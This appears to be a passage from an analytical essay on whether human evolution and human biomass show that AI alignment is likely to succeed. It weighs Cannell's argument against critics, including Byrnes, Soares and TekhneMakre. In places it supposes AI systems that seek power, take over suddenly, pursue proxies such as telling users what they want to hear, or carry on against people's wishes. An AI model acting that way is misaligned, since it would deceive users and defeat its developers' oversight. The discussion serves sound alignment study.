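Cannell's second argument concerns other species. If intelligence often broke the connection between what a species wants and how much it reproduces, he argues, some species should have developed intelligence and technology like ours and then died out because they became "too intelligent to reproduce". Archaeologists might then have found evidence of them, and he imagines them finding the ruined cities of ancient elephants or signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct. As far as he knows, nobody has found anything like this, so he infers that such failures are not common.

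He needs this argument because human survival is weak evidence by itself. Only a species that has survived can ask how often intelligent species survive, and its members would find their own species alive whether nine in ten intelligent species died out or none did. Cannell accepts that this selection effect exists. Evidence from ruins would largely avoid it, because humans could have survived and still dug up the cities of an intelligent species that had died out.

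The trouble is that missing ruins are only informative if other species had the opportunity to fail. Suppose that *n* other species on Earth reached human-like intelligence. Each then failed with probability *f*, and each failure left traces that people would have noticed with probability *d*. Assume also that people would certainly have noticed a species that succeeded. Since people have found neither ruins nor another civilisation, all *n* species must have failed without leaving noticeable traces. The probability of this is

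(*f* × (1 − *d*))ⁿ

If *n* is zero, the probability is 1 for any *f*, so the lack of ruins is no evidence of how often intelligent species fail. If *n* is one and *d* is 0.5, the probability is 45% if nine in ten species fail and 5% if one in ten does. The lack of ruins and neighbours would then be evidence that failure is common. The most plausible explanation is that *n* is zero.

A reader of the essay made much the same point without the calculation. The lack of ruins could mean that misalignment is rare, that intelligence is rare, or that intelligent species usually move beyond biology, so that the first to do so is also the last. The reader favored a combination of the last two explanations.

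Other kinds of human are the closest thing to a second case. Neanderthals made tools and used fire, and they died out about 40,000 years ago. But the usual explanations for their extinction are small populations, a changing climate and competition with modern humans, and Neanderthals never developed anything like modern technology. The sample therefore contains only modern humans, and if they had died out, no human would be here to observe it.

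In a footnote, Cannell suggests that the selection effect might even work in his favour. Successful civilisations may run many simulations of their own history, while failed ones run none. An observer who seems to be living through such a history would then probably be in a simulation run by a successful civilisation. This argument depends on the assumption that successful civilisations would run many such simulations, which archaeological evidence cannot support.

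### Many AI systems or one

Cannell compares the evolution of brains with the development of AI technology as a whole, rather than with the training of a single model. A genome specifies a brain's initial structure and how it learns, much as a short program specifies a neural network and its training method. Natural selection acts on many genomes, and researchers similarly try many programs, copying and recombining the ideas that work. To the extent that the two processes are similar, he expects AI development to be about as successful as evolution, producing systems that serve combined human interests.

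This depends on there being many AI systems. Cannell acknowledges that the analogy with a whole species would break down if the first sufficiently capable system suddenly took over the world. He compares this to a single medieval person gaining control of the world through powerful magic. He gives a 50% to 90% probability that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. He calls the remaining 10% to 50% a high probability of doom, but considers a sudden takeover by one system unlikely.

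He expects the differences among many systems to average out. Suppose each AI cares a little about people and much more about something else that varies at random from one AI to the next. Averaging the aims of N independent systems leaves the shared concern for people unchanged but shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√N. Even if the random part starts out ten times as large as the concern for people, averaging across 10,000 systems reduces it to a tenth of that concern.

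The calculation relies on the other aims being independent. Cannell expects each system to seek power for itself, which would put the systems in conflict. But developers often use similar data and methods, and they can run many copies of the same model. Any undesirable aim the systems share would survive the averaging just as well as their concern for people.

The two cases also differ because a population of AI systems could flourish with no people in it, whereas the human species can't flourish without human genes. Every human who wins a competition with other humans carries those genes. One reader of the essay similarly objected that organisms with more offspring automatically displace the others, but that no such mechanism pushes an engineered system towards its designers' aims. Cannell replied that ideas also compete and spread, and that the people who build AI have values shaped by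 thousands of years of cultural evolution. Competition of this kind favours whatever designs people choose to copy, so it helps people only if they can tell which systems serve them.

Byrnes thinks human evolution is not a great analogy for the development of highly capable AI. He proposes a different analogy and draws from it reasons for both reassurance and concern.

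## The view that human numbers are beside the point

Few of Cannell's critics dispute how many humans there are. Some argue that natural selection doesn't favour large species populations. Others make a separate argument that population size wouldn't matter even if it did, because the danger they foresee in AI comes from a system's goals, and a species can grow enormously while its members want something other than growth.

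### Shares of the gene pool and totals for the species

TekhneMakre, the forum user who later debated Cannell at length, raised the biological objection in a comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool. A gene that helps its carriers survive will often enlarge the population too, so the gene's share and the population's size tend to rise together, but TekhneMakre describes two genes for which they don't.

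Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A slightly reduces reproduction across the whole species, carriers included. A gene that made animals overgraze a shared pasture might work like this. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy of B slightly increases reproduction across the whole species.

Suppose a species has 1,000 members, and each would leave exactly one surviving offspring if neither gene existed. Each offspring copies the version of a single parent. At the start, 100 animals carry gene A. Carriers leave 20% more offspring than non-carriers, and each copy of A lowers everyone's reproduction by 0.05%, so 100 copies lower it by 5%. The next generation is

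non-carriers: 900 × 0.95 = 855

carriers: 100 × 0.95 × 1.2 = 114

The population has fallen from 1,000 to 969, while A's share has risen from 10% to nearly 12%. The table continues this calculation and shows a separate population in which 100 animals carry gene B. Each carrier leaves a sixth fewer offspring than a non-carrier and raises everyone's reproduction by 0.05%.

| Generation | Population with gene A | Share carrying A | Population with gene B | Share carrying B |
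|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 623 | 41% | 1,211 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 397 | 81% | 1,260 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 345 | 96% | 1,268 | under 0.1% |

Gene A harms carriers and non-carriers equally, so the harm cancels out of the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. That ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation, however small the population becomes. The population settles at about 333, so if the animals all weigh the same, the species has lost two-thirds of its biomass through ordinary natural selection. If the harm were severe enough and depended on A's share of the population instead of the number of copies, the species would die out.

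TekhneMakre adds the qualification that selection comes closer to favouring genes that increase a species' total numbers while the species still has room to expand. But the species soon fills the available space, and competition becomes zero-sum again. Human numbers have grown for most of the time since people adopted agriculture, so recent human evolution may be closer to this exception. The main human wants, however, are much older than agriculture.

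Fitness is relative, so it is also odd to call a whole species fit. Byrnes notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that the average inclusive genetic fitness across a species is the same by definition. If one person's genes take up a larger share of the gene pool, other people's take up a smaller one, whether there are 10,000 people or 8 billion. In the discussion of *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, one reader called it a category error to treat a species as a winner because it has more members. The reader's example was the first shark that ate its siblings in the womb. It improved its own fitness but may have made the species less likely to survive.

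One of Cannell's readers thought relative frequency couldn't be the right measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from 1 million to 10 while raising its own share to 100% would get a perfect score. Most people would call that an evolutionary failure, but selection has no general mechanism for preventing such outcomes. Another participant pointed to gene drives, stretches of DNA that get into more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring and can therefore spread even if they harm their carriers. Other genes may evolve to suppress a gene drive, but they spread because suppression benefits them, and any benefit to the species is incidental.

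### A goal chosen after the result

TekhneMakre also accuses Cannell of working backwards from the result. If someone can run a huge search, pick out an extreme result, and then say the search was for that result all along, no search can ever miss its target, and misalignment is impossible by definition. The same objection could be made against biomass, because people proposed weight as what evolution had been maximising only after they noticed that humans and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals.

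Cannell answers that misalignment was possible and that the ruins of extinct intelligent species would have revealed it, so his definition does exclude something. However, he also writes that anything short of extinction "wasn't an alignment failure, period". By that rule, the population that lost two-thirds of its members to gene A is a success, and so is every species alive today. The rule also makes the census irrelevant, because a single surviving tribe would pass as easily as 390 Mt of people.

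He has a better answer on the biology. Genes spread within a species, but species also compete with one another, as do the partly separate groups within a species. A gene like A may take over one local population and ruin it, while limited interbreeding slows its spread to the others. Organisms have evolved defences against viruses and self-copying stretches of DNA, which Cannell cites as evidence that selection at higher levels counteracts harmful genes. Another reader added that some ancestral species have always left more descendant species than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did.

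Selection between populations exists, but it is usually weak. Suppose the population with gene A lives on one island, and 1,000 animals without it live on another. After 30 generations the first island has 345 animals, of which 332 carry A, and the second still has 1,000. A's share across both islands has risen from 5% to 25%, even though the island without it did much better. Animals from the second island could reverse this by repeatedly taking over the first, but a single carrier travelling the other way could start the same decline there. Selection between whole species is slower still. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so there are roughly 50,000 human generations of selection within a species for each opportunity for selection between species.

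In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre separates two processes that people call "evolution". One is the general tendency of anything that copies itself well, whether a gene, an organism or an idea, to become common. The other is the particular lineage that led to humans, in which each generation inherited the genes of the ancestors who had out-reproduced their neighbours. Human abundance looks like a success for the general tendency, but nearly all the selection that shaped human brains took place within the lineage.

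Cannell considers this distinction irrelevant and draws a comparison with business. Most innovation in a large company may come from competition between its own employees, but the company still largely optimises for profit. The comparison leaves out the managers and shareholders who enforce that goal. They track total profit and can dismiss an employee who gains at the company's expense. No one does this for a species, so gene A keeps spreading. TekhneMakre therefore has the stronger case on the biology. Human biomass is one of many consequences of selection, and there is little reason to think that selection was for biomass.

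### What people want

Even if selection did favour heavy species, pessimists could still object that people aren't motivated to make their species heavy. In a comment on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, Byrnes reduces the lesson of human evolution to two claims. He uses "reward function" to mean the rule by which a learning process scores behaviour.

- **Claim A:** If a learning algorithm's reward function is X, the models it trains will not necessarily explicitly desire X.
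- **Claim B:** Claim A is true even of a model that fully understands what X is, and that this algorithm created it.

Every animal is an example of Claim A, usually for the trivial reason that it has no concept of genetic fitness and so can't want it. Byrnes thinks humans are the only example of Claim B. One biologist who understands natural selection and prefers not to have children is enough to establish Claim B.

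Byrnes points out that neither claim requires humans to be the "winners" of evolution. If only 100,000 people existed, weighing 5,000 tonnes together, both claims would be just as true, as long as some of them had learned biology. Byrnes also can't see why it would matter that trees or bacteria exceed humans on some measures. Pessimists discuss humans because humans can understand the process that made them, and trees would not illustrate Claim B however many there were.

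Cannell disputes even Claim A. He argues that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin desired genetic fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists named it. That may be true of some Sumerians, but Claim B is about people who have the concept, and many of them knowingly choose something else. Both claims are very secure because they are only claims that a mismatch can happen.

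Soares tests what people want by imagining an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that serves the same purpose for your genetic fitness. It would still lead you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, for example, but it would do so by calculation and see further ahead. If you worry that the change would put off potential partners, your attractiveness will be adjusted to compensate. A creature that wanted only genetic fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he doubts that other people who refuse do so because they have counted their future descendants.

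Soares makes a similar point about children. Many parents care intensely about their children, and few would stop caring if the children somehow moved from cells to silicon and no longer had genomes. He concedes that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would already have produced it. This supports Cannell's view that the human collection of wants was a good design, but it doesn't make genetic fitness one of those wants.

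In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on what happens as a creature gains power. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares returned to the example of sweet food, saying that the gap between what people pursued and what helped them was small until their technology improved, and then became large. He expects something similar to happen with AI systems that are helpful today.

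*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes and criticises a passage in which the book divides the problem into several gaps. What developers think they are asking for may differ from what they train the AI to do. The motives that form inside the AI may differ from both, and the AI may satisfy those motives in new ways once it has more power. Human biomass is relevant mainly to the last gap, because it is evidence of what human wants have led to so far but provides little evidence of which wants formed.

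Some optimists reply that people do want roughly what selection favoured. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a forum essay critical of the analogy, disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that most people don't care about genetic fitness "in the deep sense". They accept that people care about love and family, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but doubt that people care about genes specifically. The essay replies that passing on traits is what propagating genes consists of, because natural selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecules encode them. It adds that most people want many people like themselves to exist in the future.

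That correction is fair, since a woman who hopes that her daughter will have her eyes and her temper wants something close to what selection favours. But parents also want to pass on their language, religion and opinions, which are not inherited genetically, and few people want their own traits to replace everyone else's. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, the outcome that someone who wanted only to maximise their genes' share would most want.

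### What would stand for biomass in AI

Drawing a conclusion about AI from human biomass requires an AI equivalent of biomass. The most literal candidate is the number of running copies of an AI system, or their share of the world's computing power. By this measure, an AI that filled every data centre would be as successful as humans are. But nobody builds AI in order to have as much of it as possible, and people have little reason to welcome such an outcome unless the AI serves them. The census is closer to a warning, because people could end up in the position of wild mammals, which lost most of their share of mammal biomass largely because humans were pursuing other goals, as when industrial whalers killed whales for oil and not out of hostility.

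Another candidate is the score that an AI receives in training, such as high ratings from users or tests passed. This is the closest match in mechanism, because training responds to scores much as selection responds to reproduction. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, suggests that a chatbot's equivalents of liking sex might include being polite, ending a response with a question, getting people to press the like button, and telling people what they want to hear. All of these go along with good behaviour during training, but developers would regret making any of them an end in itself. A world full of highly rated conversations could therefore be the AI equivalent of human biomass and still not be what anyone wanted.

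The optimist needs a third candidate, namely whatever the developers ultimately want. Cannell translates his argument this way, with human welfare taking the place of gene copies. But no training process measures human welfare directly. TekhneMakre distinguishes the criteria developers use day to day to decide which changes to a system to keep from their hopes for the long-run future, such as a flourishing civilisation that makes art and understands the world. Natural selection has no equivalent of these hopes, although it has something like the criteria.

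This led TekhneMakre to drop some of the pessimists' usual wording. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* introduces two terms for what people had been calling misalignment. A creature is "selection-misaligned" if it is a capable planner pursuing one thing, produced by a process that selected for another. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it then undermines that agent's goals. TekhneMakre says that humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage but can't be values-misaligned with it, since evolution is not an agent and has no goals to undermine. Developers do have goals, so an AI could be misaligned with them in both ways.

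Soares accepts that natural selection isn't coherent enough to want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because people's wishes are also inconsistent in places. He imagines a powerful AI noting that people might object to its plans under some interpretations of what they want, and carrying on anyway.

### Whether a good score will last

A farmer who breeds cows for milk has no reason to care what motivates them. The farmer controls where they live and what they eat, so a good yield is enough. Good scores are likewise enough for a simple AI system that its developers have tested in nearly every situation it will meet. Motives start to matter when a system has options that nobody tested, because developers must then use its past scores to predict its behaviour in new circumstances.

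How much a good score reveals about motives depends on how likely the same score would be under different ones. Write *M* for a creature that wants what the process selects for, and *P* for one that wants proxies. Then

odds of *M* against *P* after seeing the score = odds before × (chance of the score given *M* ÷ chance of the score given *P*)

Suppose a species as clever as ours would reach huge numbers by now with a probability of 90% if its members cared above all about having descendants, and 80% if they cared about comfort, sex, status and their families. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would be fairly close together, because farms and medicine are useful to both kinds of creature. With these figures, someone who began with even odds between the two sets of motives would move only to about 53 to 47 in favor of descendants after learning how numerous humans are. Human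 dominance rules out some motives, such as a universal wish for celibacy, but it is only weak evidence about the motives disputed in this debate.

Cannell can reply that only results matter, but that leaves the question of whether good results will continue. Byrnes offers a fictional story, as an alternative to the evolution analogy, that bears on this question. In it, a demigod called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have close to the highest inclusive genetic fitness available, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a brain that learns during its lifetime, along with innate drives. She makes them dislike pain so that they avoid injury, and like sweet things so that they eat sugary food. She tests groups of them in Africa, makes some adjustments, and leaves. Ev stands for the programmers, and what a person learns in a lifetime stands for an AI's training.

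When Ev returns in 2025, she is surprised by much of what she finds. People who dislike the hunger she designed suppress it with Ozempic, and those who don't want to be fertile take hormonal contraceptives. She gave humans a drive to explore so that they would explore their surroundings, but some satisfy it by staying indoors and playing video games. In the test environment, her humans behaved in ways that were good for their fitness, although none of them had fitness as a goal. Byrnes argues that the lack of that goal mattered more as people gained the power to reshape their surroundings.

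Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024), questions the usual account that people have abandoned reproduction in favour of the urges that once produced it. Byrnes groups her with Cannell and summarises their view as being that Ev has done well, because humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle the universe. He thinks the question of whether Ev should be pleased has no answer, because she is fictional and many different goals could have led her to design the same humans. He takes from the story that Ev was surprised and that developers may be too.

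Byrnes also explains why past performance is an especially poor guide in this case. In his story, Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and when they later behave in unexpected ways, it is usually because something outside them changed, such as the climate. Humans, however, keep changing their own circumstances by inventing things. An AI that can develop new ideas and technologies would similarly keep creating situations that its training never covered. Harms gives the example of a human mind that is uploaded to a computer and then alters itself so that all it wants is to work as an accountant and accumulate money. Just as prehistoric life did little to prepare people for condoms, a language model's training has done little to prepare it for the question of how to treat such a being.

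Byrnes's review describes a good counterargument from the AI researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who argue that it is generally easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. So if an AI acquires human preferences, they may cover actions far beyond its present abilities. Byrnes accepts that a robust motivation could work like this, but questions whether training will produce one that survives repeated changes in how the AI understands the world.

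The strongest reason to think that AI developers will do better than Ev is that they can supervise their systems. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system before release, inspect its internal workings and correct it while it runs. Byrnes calls this an important point that changes the picture, though he doubts that people will be able to follow everything a highly autonomous system does. This reason for hope does not depend on human biomass, since no one supervised human evolution.

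### Replies that reject the comparison

Many optimists would rather discard the analogy between evolution and AI training than use it to support their own view. Pope took this position in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), and Byrnes agrees with him that the two are too different for detailed lessons to carry over.

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, explain the difference in terms of control. Selection can only change the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the brain would hold more than 10,000 times as much information. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, acts on every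 connection directly. In their view, this makes it much more like human learning than like evolution, and human learning is fairly predictable. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will probably come to think so too.

This is a strong objection to treating the human case as a forecast, because it gives a reason why evolution in particular would have had trouble instilling a precise goal. It is weaker against the basic worry. Gradient descent can adjust every connection, but it does so according to how the outputs score, and different motives can produce the same outputs. Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, any of which would get the barn painted. The child's opinion of moneylending is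 also easiest to predict while the child stays in the same community.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the difference between the two processes in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, which list it among the questions that the chapter covers implicitly. Harms concedes that the main text doesn't examine every disanalogy, and he responds to several that the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog raised in a review. The blogger argued that evolution selected for fitness and never for caring about fitness, and that creatures would have come to care about it if selection had favoured that directly. Harms replies that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good behaviour, is the same in this respect, because the reward depends on what the system does and not on why. The blogger also argued that developers, unlike evolution, deliberately prepare a system for unfamiliar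 situations. Harms agrees that this difference is important and gives some hope, but he doubts that AI companies are doing enough of this preparation or could foresee every technology that will matter.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that using evolution to predict how AI will turn out is out of date. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained systems behave in situations outside their training. The essay compares relying on evolution today to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million, when there is evidence about that war itself. It also argues that no genome could reliably make an adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment, so evolution's failure to produce such people is very weak evidence that developers will fail with AI. The only conclusion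 it accepts from the human case is about as modest as Byrnes's Claim A.

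## The view that evolutionary success has no single scale

Cannell measures evolutionary success by the number of gene copies and TekhneMakre by share of the gene pool, and each treats the chosen measure as the one that comes from evolution itself. Some biologists and philosophers doubt that any measure does. On their view, the claim that humans are successful is incomplete without a stated standard, and a species can do well by one standard and badly by another, with no overall result.

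### Why the word needs a standard

*Evolutionary Success* (2023), by the biologist Daniel McShea, starts from the point that "success" is a value term. McShea thinks it is too quick to reply that natural selection defines success in evolution as the rules of tennis define winning. If biologists only wanted to report what a process favours, they could use a neutral word such as "trend", and he suspects that they choose "success" because it puts a positive spin on the trend. He also imagines a species that keeps expanding by using up its resources and destroying its competitors. Many people would hesitate to call it successful, although the process favoured it.

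Evolution also promotes things that have nothing to do with winning. McShea and a colleague, Robert Brandon, argue that diversity and complexity tend to increase even without selection, because accidents accumulate separately in each lineage. Suppose the average body length in each of many lineages changes at random by 1 mm, up or down, in every period. After *t* periods the average across all the lineages has hardly moved, but a typical lineage is about √*t* mm away from it, which is 10 mm after 100 periods and 100 mm after 10,000. If success is whatever evolution promotes, then it includes diversity, on which humans have a poor record. The philosopher Andrew Buskell notes in *Human Success*, a review of the book that contains McShea's chapter, that wiping out other species might count against humans on some measures.

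McShea considers six possible sources of a standard: God, reason, nature, culture, the individual and human nature. He rejects God because nobody has reliable access to God's preferences, and reason because, as David Hume argued, no values follow logically from facts. Cultures disagree with one another, as do individuals, and nothing could settle their disagreements. Nature, taken literally, has no values, since everything that happens is equally natural. That leaves him with two usable standards. One is human nature, meaning what people everywhere tend to approve of. The other is what evolution tends to promote, which nature "values" only in a metaphorical sense.

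McShea insists that writers keep to whichever standard of success they pick. His example is someone who adopts population growth as the standard, shows that humans have succeeded by it for most of their history, and then counts effective population control as further evidence of success. That last judgement relies on a different standard, which is what people like, such as plentiful resources and happiness. He regards the two standards as independent, so success by one is not evidence of success by the other.

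Cannell judges evolution by gene copies and AI development by human welfare. He compares each process with its own target, so he does not make this mistake.

The size of the human population is weak evidence of how well people are doing, so it is a mistake to treat it as a sign that life has gone well for them. Cannell's comparison of human success to a "positive singularity" comes close to this mistake.

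McShea expects no "evolutionary bottom line", even if the standard is what evolution promotes. He lists about twenty quantities that biologists have suggested increase over the long term, including intelligence, resistance to extinction and ecological dominance. Researchers have measured such a trend across all life and its whole history for only three: body size, the rate of energy use per gram, and the number of levels of parts within wholes. The total weight of a species is not on the list, though McShea says the list is incomplete and could include population size. Without a theory that combines all these quantities, nobody knows how much each should count.

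He also separates a trend, a net change over time, from a tendency, a force that could produce one. The growth of human biomass since 1850 is a trend, and it is evidence of what evolution promotes only if evolution drove it. Record holders should be interpreted with particular caution because the largest value in a growing collection tends to rise by chance. In a normal distribution, the largest of 10 random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Some mammal species must rank first in total biomass, but luck is a poor explanation of the human lead. Fin whales, the wild species with the most biomass in the census, have about a fiftieth as much as people do.

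### Dominance and persistence

In *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (1990), the entomologist Edward O. Wilson distinguished success from dominance, which people often confuse. He defined success as how long a clade (a species and all its descendants) lasts, and dominance as how abundant the clade is and how much biomass and energy it controls.

Wilson's main example was the social insects, such as ants and termites. About 2% of the insect species then described were highly social (13,000 of 750,000), but Wilson estimated that they made up more than half of all insect biomass. Researchers had measured their share in one Brazilian forest at about 80%. Wilson admitted that few such measurements existed elsewhere and that his worldwide figure rested on a strong impression. He also thought that social insects had taken the best nest sites and pushed solitary species out to distant twigs, leaf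 surfaces and crumbling wood.

By these definitions the mammal census measures dominance. Humans are an even more lopsided case than ants, since one species among roughly 5,000 makes up 36% of the weight. The census covers only part of what Wilson meant, however, because weight leaves out most of the energy a group commands. His definition also gives livestock a place in the human account as biomass that people control, whatever cattle do for human genes. (See "Whether livestock count towards human success".)

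The census is irrelevant to success in Wilson's sense. Buskell's example of success by persistence is the horseshoe crab, whose four living species belong to a lineage that dates from the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago. Modern humans have existed for less than a thousandth of that time, but horseshoe crabs make up a negligible part of animal biomass.

Persistence is a very weak test of evolutionary success if a species only has to have survived until now, because humans and every living species of beetle pass it equally. *E.O. Wilson on mammalian evolution* (2016), an excerpt from a later book by Wilson, calls every surviving species "a champion in a club of champions", because more than 99% of species have disappeared.

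Buskell also stresses that success is relative to a comparison group, and he credits the anthropologist Susan Antón with showing that many writers choose the wrong one. They compare humans with other primates, as Cannell does, even though human ancestors left the usual primate way of life nearly two million years ago. Antón would compare modern humans with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that also spread over a vast territory. Modern humans reached far higher population densities, but *Homo erectus* lasted several times as long as modern humans have so far.

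Two standards can give opposite results for the same lineage. Neanderthals are extinct, but The Conversation's *8 billion people* points out that they are more successful today than ever if success means copies of DNA. They numbered fewer than 150,000 when they were last a distinct population. If each of today's 8 billion people carried 1% Neanderthal DNA, a rough figure for illustration, together they would carry as much of it as 80 million Neanderthals, more than 500 times that earlier population.

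### Measures that carry praise

Hugh Desmond and Grant Ramsey, the philosophers who edited the book that Buskell reviewed, consider in *Introduction* (2023) whether "success" could be shorthand for something measurable, such as geographic range, population size or ecological dominance. Human success would then be the same sort of fact as the worldwide spread of an ant species. Different species would succeed in different ways, and Desmond and Ramsey suggest that tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, do very well by population size or range.

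They don't think this covers everything people mean by "success". The word also suggests a good life, or power, as when someone sacrifices friends and family to a desire for success. They compare the human species to a burger chain that has found a formula and expanded into every market, which is impressive but harms local restaurants. Wilson had also noticed the problem. He called "success" and "dominance" risky words in biology, but thought that biologists needed them and that the words described something real.

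The praise implied by "success" can stand in for a missing premise in an argument about AI. "Evolution succeeded with humans, so developers can succeed with AI" sounds natural because both halves use the same word. If the first half instead states the measure, "humans make up 36% of mammal biomass", the second half doesn't follow without a premise about why that percentage resembles what developers want. Pessimists who describe humans as evolution's "failure" need a similar premise.

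### Choosing what to count

The LessWrong post under which Byrnes made his Claims A and B tries several measures and reaches a similar conclusion. Bacteria rank first by number of individuals, trees by weight, and algae and grasses by the energy that flows through them. The post's author says the aim was to explore the question, not to argue for a conclusion about AI.

Each measure has a defect. A count of individuals depends on where one individual ends and the next begins, which is unclear for a grove of aspens growing from one root system. Weight avoids that problem, and it suits trees because they compete for height, but the author worries that it favours organisms that stay still over more dynamic ones such as humans. Energy flow counts the same energy more than once, because it passes through several organisms. If grass captures 1,000 units, the antelopes that eat it take in 100 of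 them, and lions then take in 10, the total is 1,110 units, although only 1,000 entered the system.

The author knew of no measure on which humans come first but suspected that one existed. A reader proposed "energy controlled", which adds the output of power stations and the fuel burned in cars and boilers to the energy in people's food. Humans probably come first on that measure, but TekhneMakre's objection to choosing goals after the result is known also applies to it.

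Other readers questioned the search for a measure of success. One compared it to declaring one stream in a river delta the most successful at reaching the sea. Another imagined an ecosystem that settles with 90% of its members following strategy A and 10% following strategy B, and thought it silly to ask which was winning. The theory of natural selection supports this. If the proportions have stopped changing, followers of A and B must be leaving the same number of offspring on average, so the larger group is no fitter.

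The same reader accepted that A could be winning while its share was still rising, and thought humans were winners in roughly this sense, because their way of life supports far more people than it did 200,000 years ago. Comparing a species with its own past avoids ranking it against bacteria. It also makes the eightfold growth in human biomass since 1850 more relevant than the human share of mammals today.

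### Doing well on most standards

The optimist can accept nearly all of this. A species can do well on most of the available scales even if there is no correct way to combine them. Humans are numerous for a large animal and widespread, with a large total biomass and control over a great deal of energy. The optimist's argument requires only that evolution produced an intelligent species that does well by most reasonable standards, even if bacteria do well too.

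Some ecologists would deny that species differ much in the first place. On the "equal fitness paradigm", every species is about equally fit, because each gram of parent produces roughly one gram of surviving offspring over a lifetime. The ecologist Douglas Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, replies that this is simply what happens in any population that is neither growing nor shrinking, and that it ignores how quickly organisms reproduce. A common alternative is the rate of increase

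*r* = ln(*R*₀) ÷ *G*

where *R*₀ is the average number of daughters a female has over her life and *G* is the length of a generation. Suppose that female deer and female mice each leave two daughters, but a generation takes four years for deer and three months for mice. After four years the deer have doubled, while the mice have doubled sixteen times and are 65,536 times as numerous. Humans do badly on this measure, because a human generation lasts two decades or more.

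But Glazier's evidence mostly supports the optimist. Abundant species tend to be widespread, and species that are both tend to persist longer than rare, restricted relatives. Dominance as Wilson defines it is therefore some evidence of success as he defines it. Because of the same correlations, high scores for numbers, weight and range partly count one achievement three times. The correlations are also averages across many species, with exceptions, and none of those species could build weapons or other technologies that could wipe it out.

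Combining the measures still requires weights. According to Buskell, the anthropologist Matt Grove treats success as a complex of population size, geographical spread and biomass, a combination that leaves out persistence and suits humans very well. To see how much the weights matter, suppose that modern humans outnumber *Homo erectus* at its peak by 10,000 to 1, a figure invented for the example, and have lasted a sixth as long. Give numbers a weight of *w* and duration the rest:

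human lead = 10,000^*w* × (1/6)^(1 − *w*)

If numbers and persistence are weighted equally, humans are ahead of *Homo erectus* by about 41 to 1. Humans stay ahead unless numbers receive less than about 16% of the weight, and at 10% *Homo erectus* is ahead by 2 to 1. The reply therefore holds for most weightings, though someone who cares almost entirely about persistence can reject it without making a mistake.

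Doing well by most standards is less clearly the right goal for an AI. Developers have particular aims, and a system could do well by nine plausible standards but fail by the one they care about.

Whether humans will succeed by the standard of persistence, the one closest to what pessimists fear, is still unknown. Desmond and Ramsey report that two of their contributors, Kathryn Demps and Peter Richerson, are cautious about calling humans an evolutionary success yet, because the species' explosive growth has taken so little time.

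## Counting individuals or weighing them

Counting and weighing produce similar results for animals of similar size. There are at least 27,000 people for each chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee weighs almost as much as an average person, so people outweigh chimpanzees by a similar factor. The results diverge when the animals differ greatly in size, and mammals range from 2-gram bats to 100-tonne blue whales.

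Bats account for two-thirds of individual wild land mammals but less than a tenth of their weight. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports the census's counts of almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents. Our World in Data puts bats at 7% of the weight, about 1.5 Mt, or 27 g per bat. An average savanna elephant weighs 2.6 tonnes, as much as nearly 100,000 bats. Greenspoon and colleagues found that the three elephant species together weigh about as much as all 1,200 bat species.

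According to the census, there are seven bats for every person, although the forum comment that proposed biomass as a measure of genetic success claimed that there are almost as many humans as bats. There are about 84 billion wild land mammals. Adding 8 billion people, about 5 billion farm mammals, and pets, rats and house mice brings the total to around 100 billion. Humans are therefore about 8% of mammals by number, compared with 36% by weight.

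The human share by number, 8%, is much less certain than the share by weight, 36%. Species under 1 kg make up more than 95% of wild individuals on land but only a fifth of the weight, and hardly anyone has counted them. If the census missed half of these small animals, there would be about 180 billion mammals in total. The human share by number would then fall to 4.4%, but the share by weight would fall by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. This is a practical reason for ecologists to prefer weight.

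### Body size and population density

Barnosky's formula for the density of extinct herbivores reflects a pattern that holds among living mammals. Damuth (1981), in *Population density and body size in mammals*, plotted the densities of 307 plant-eating species against their adult weights and found that the points lay near the line

log *D* = 4.23 − 0.75 × log *W*

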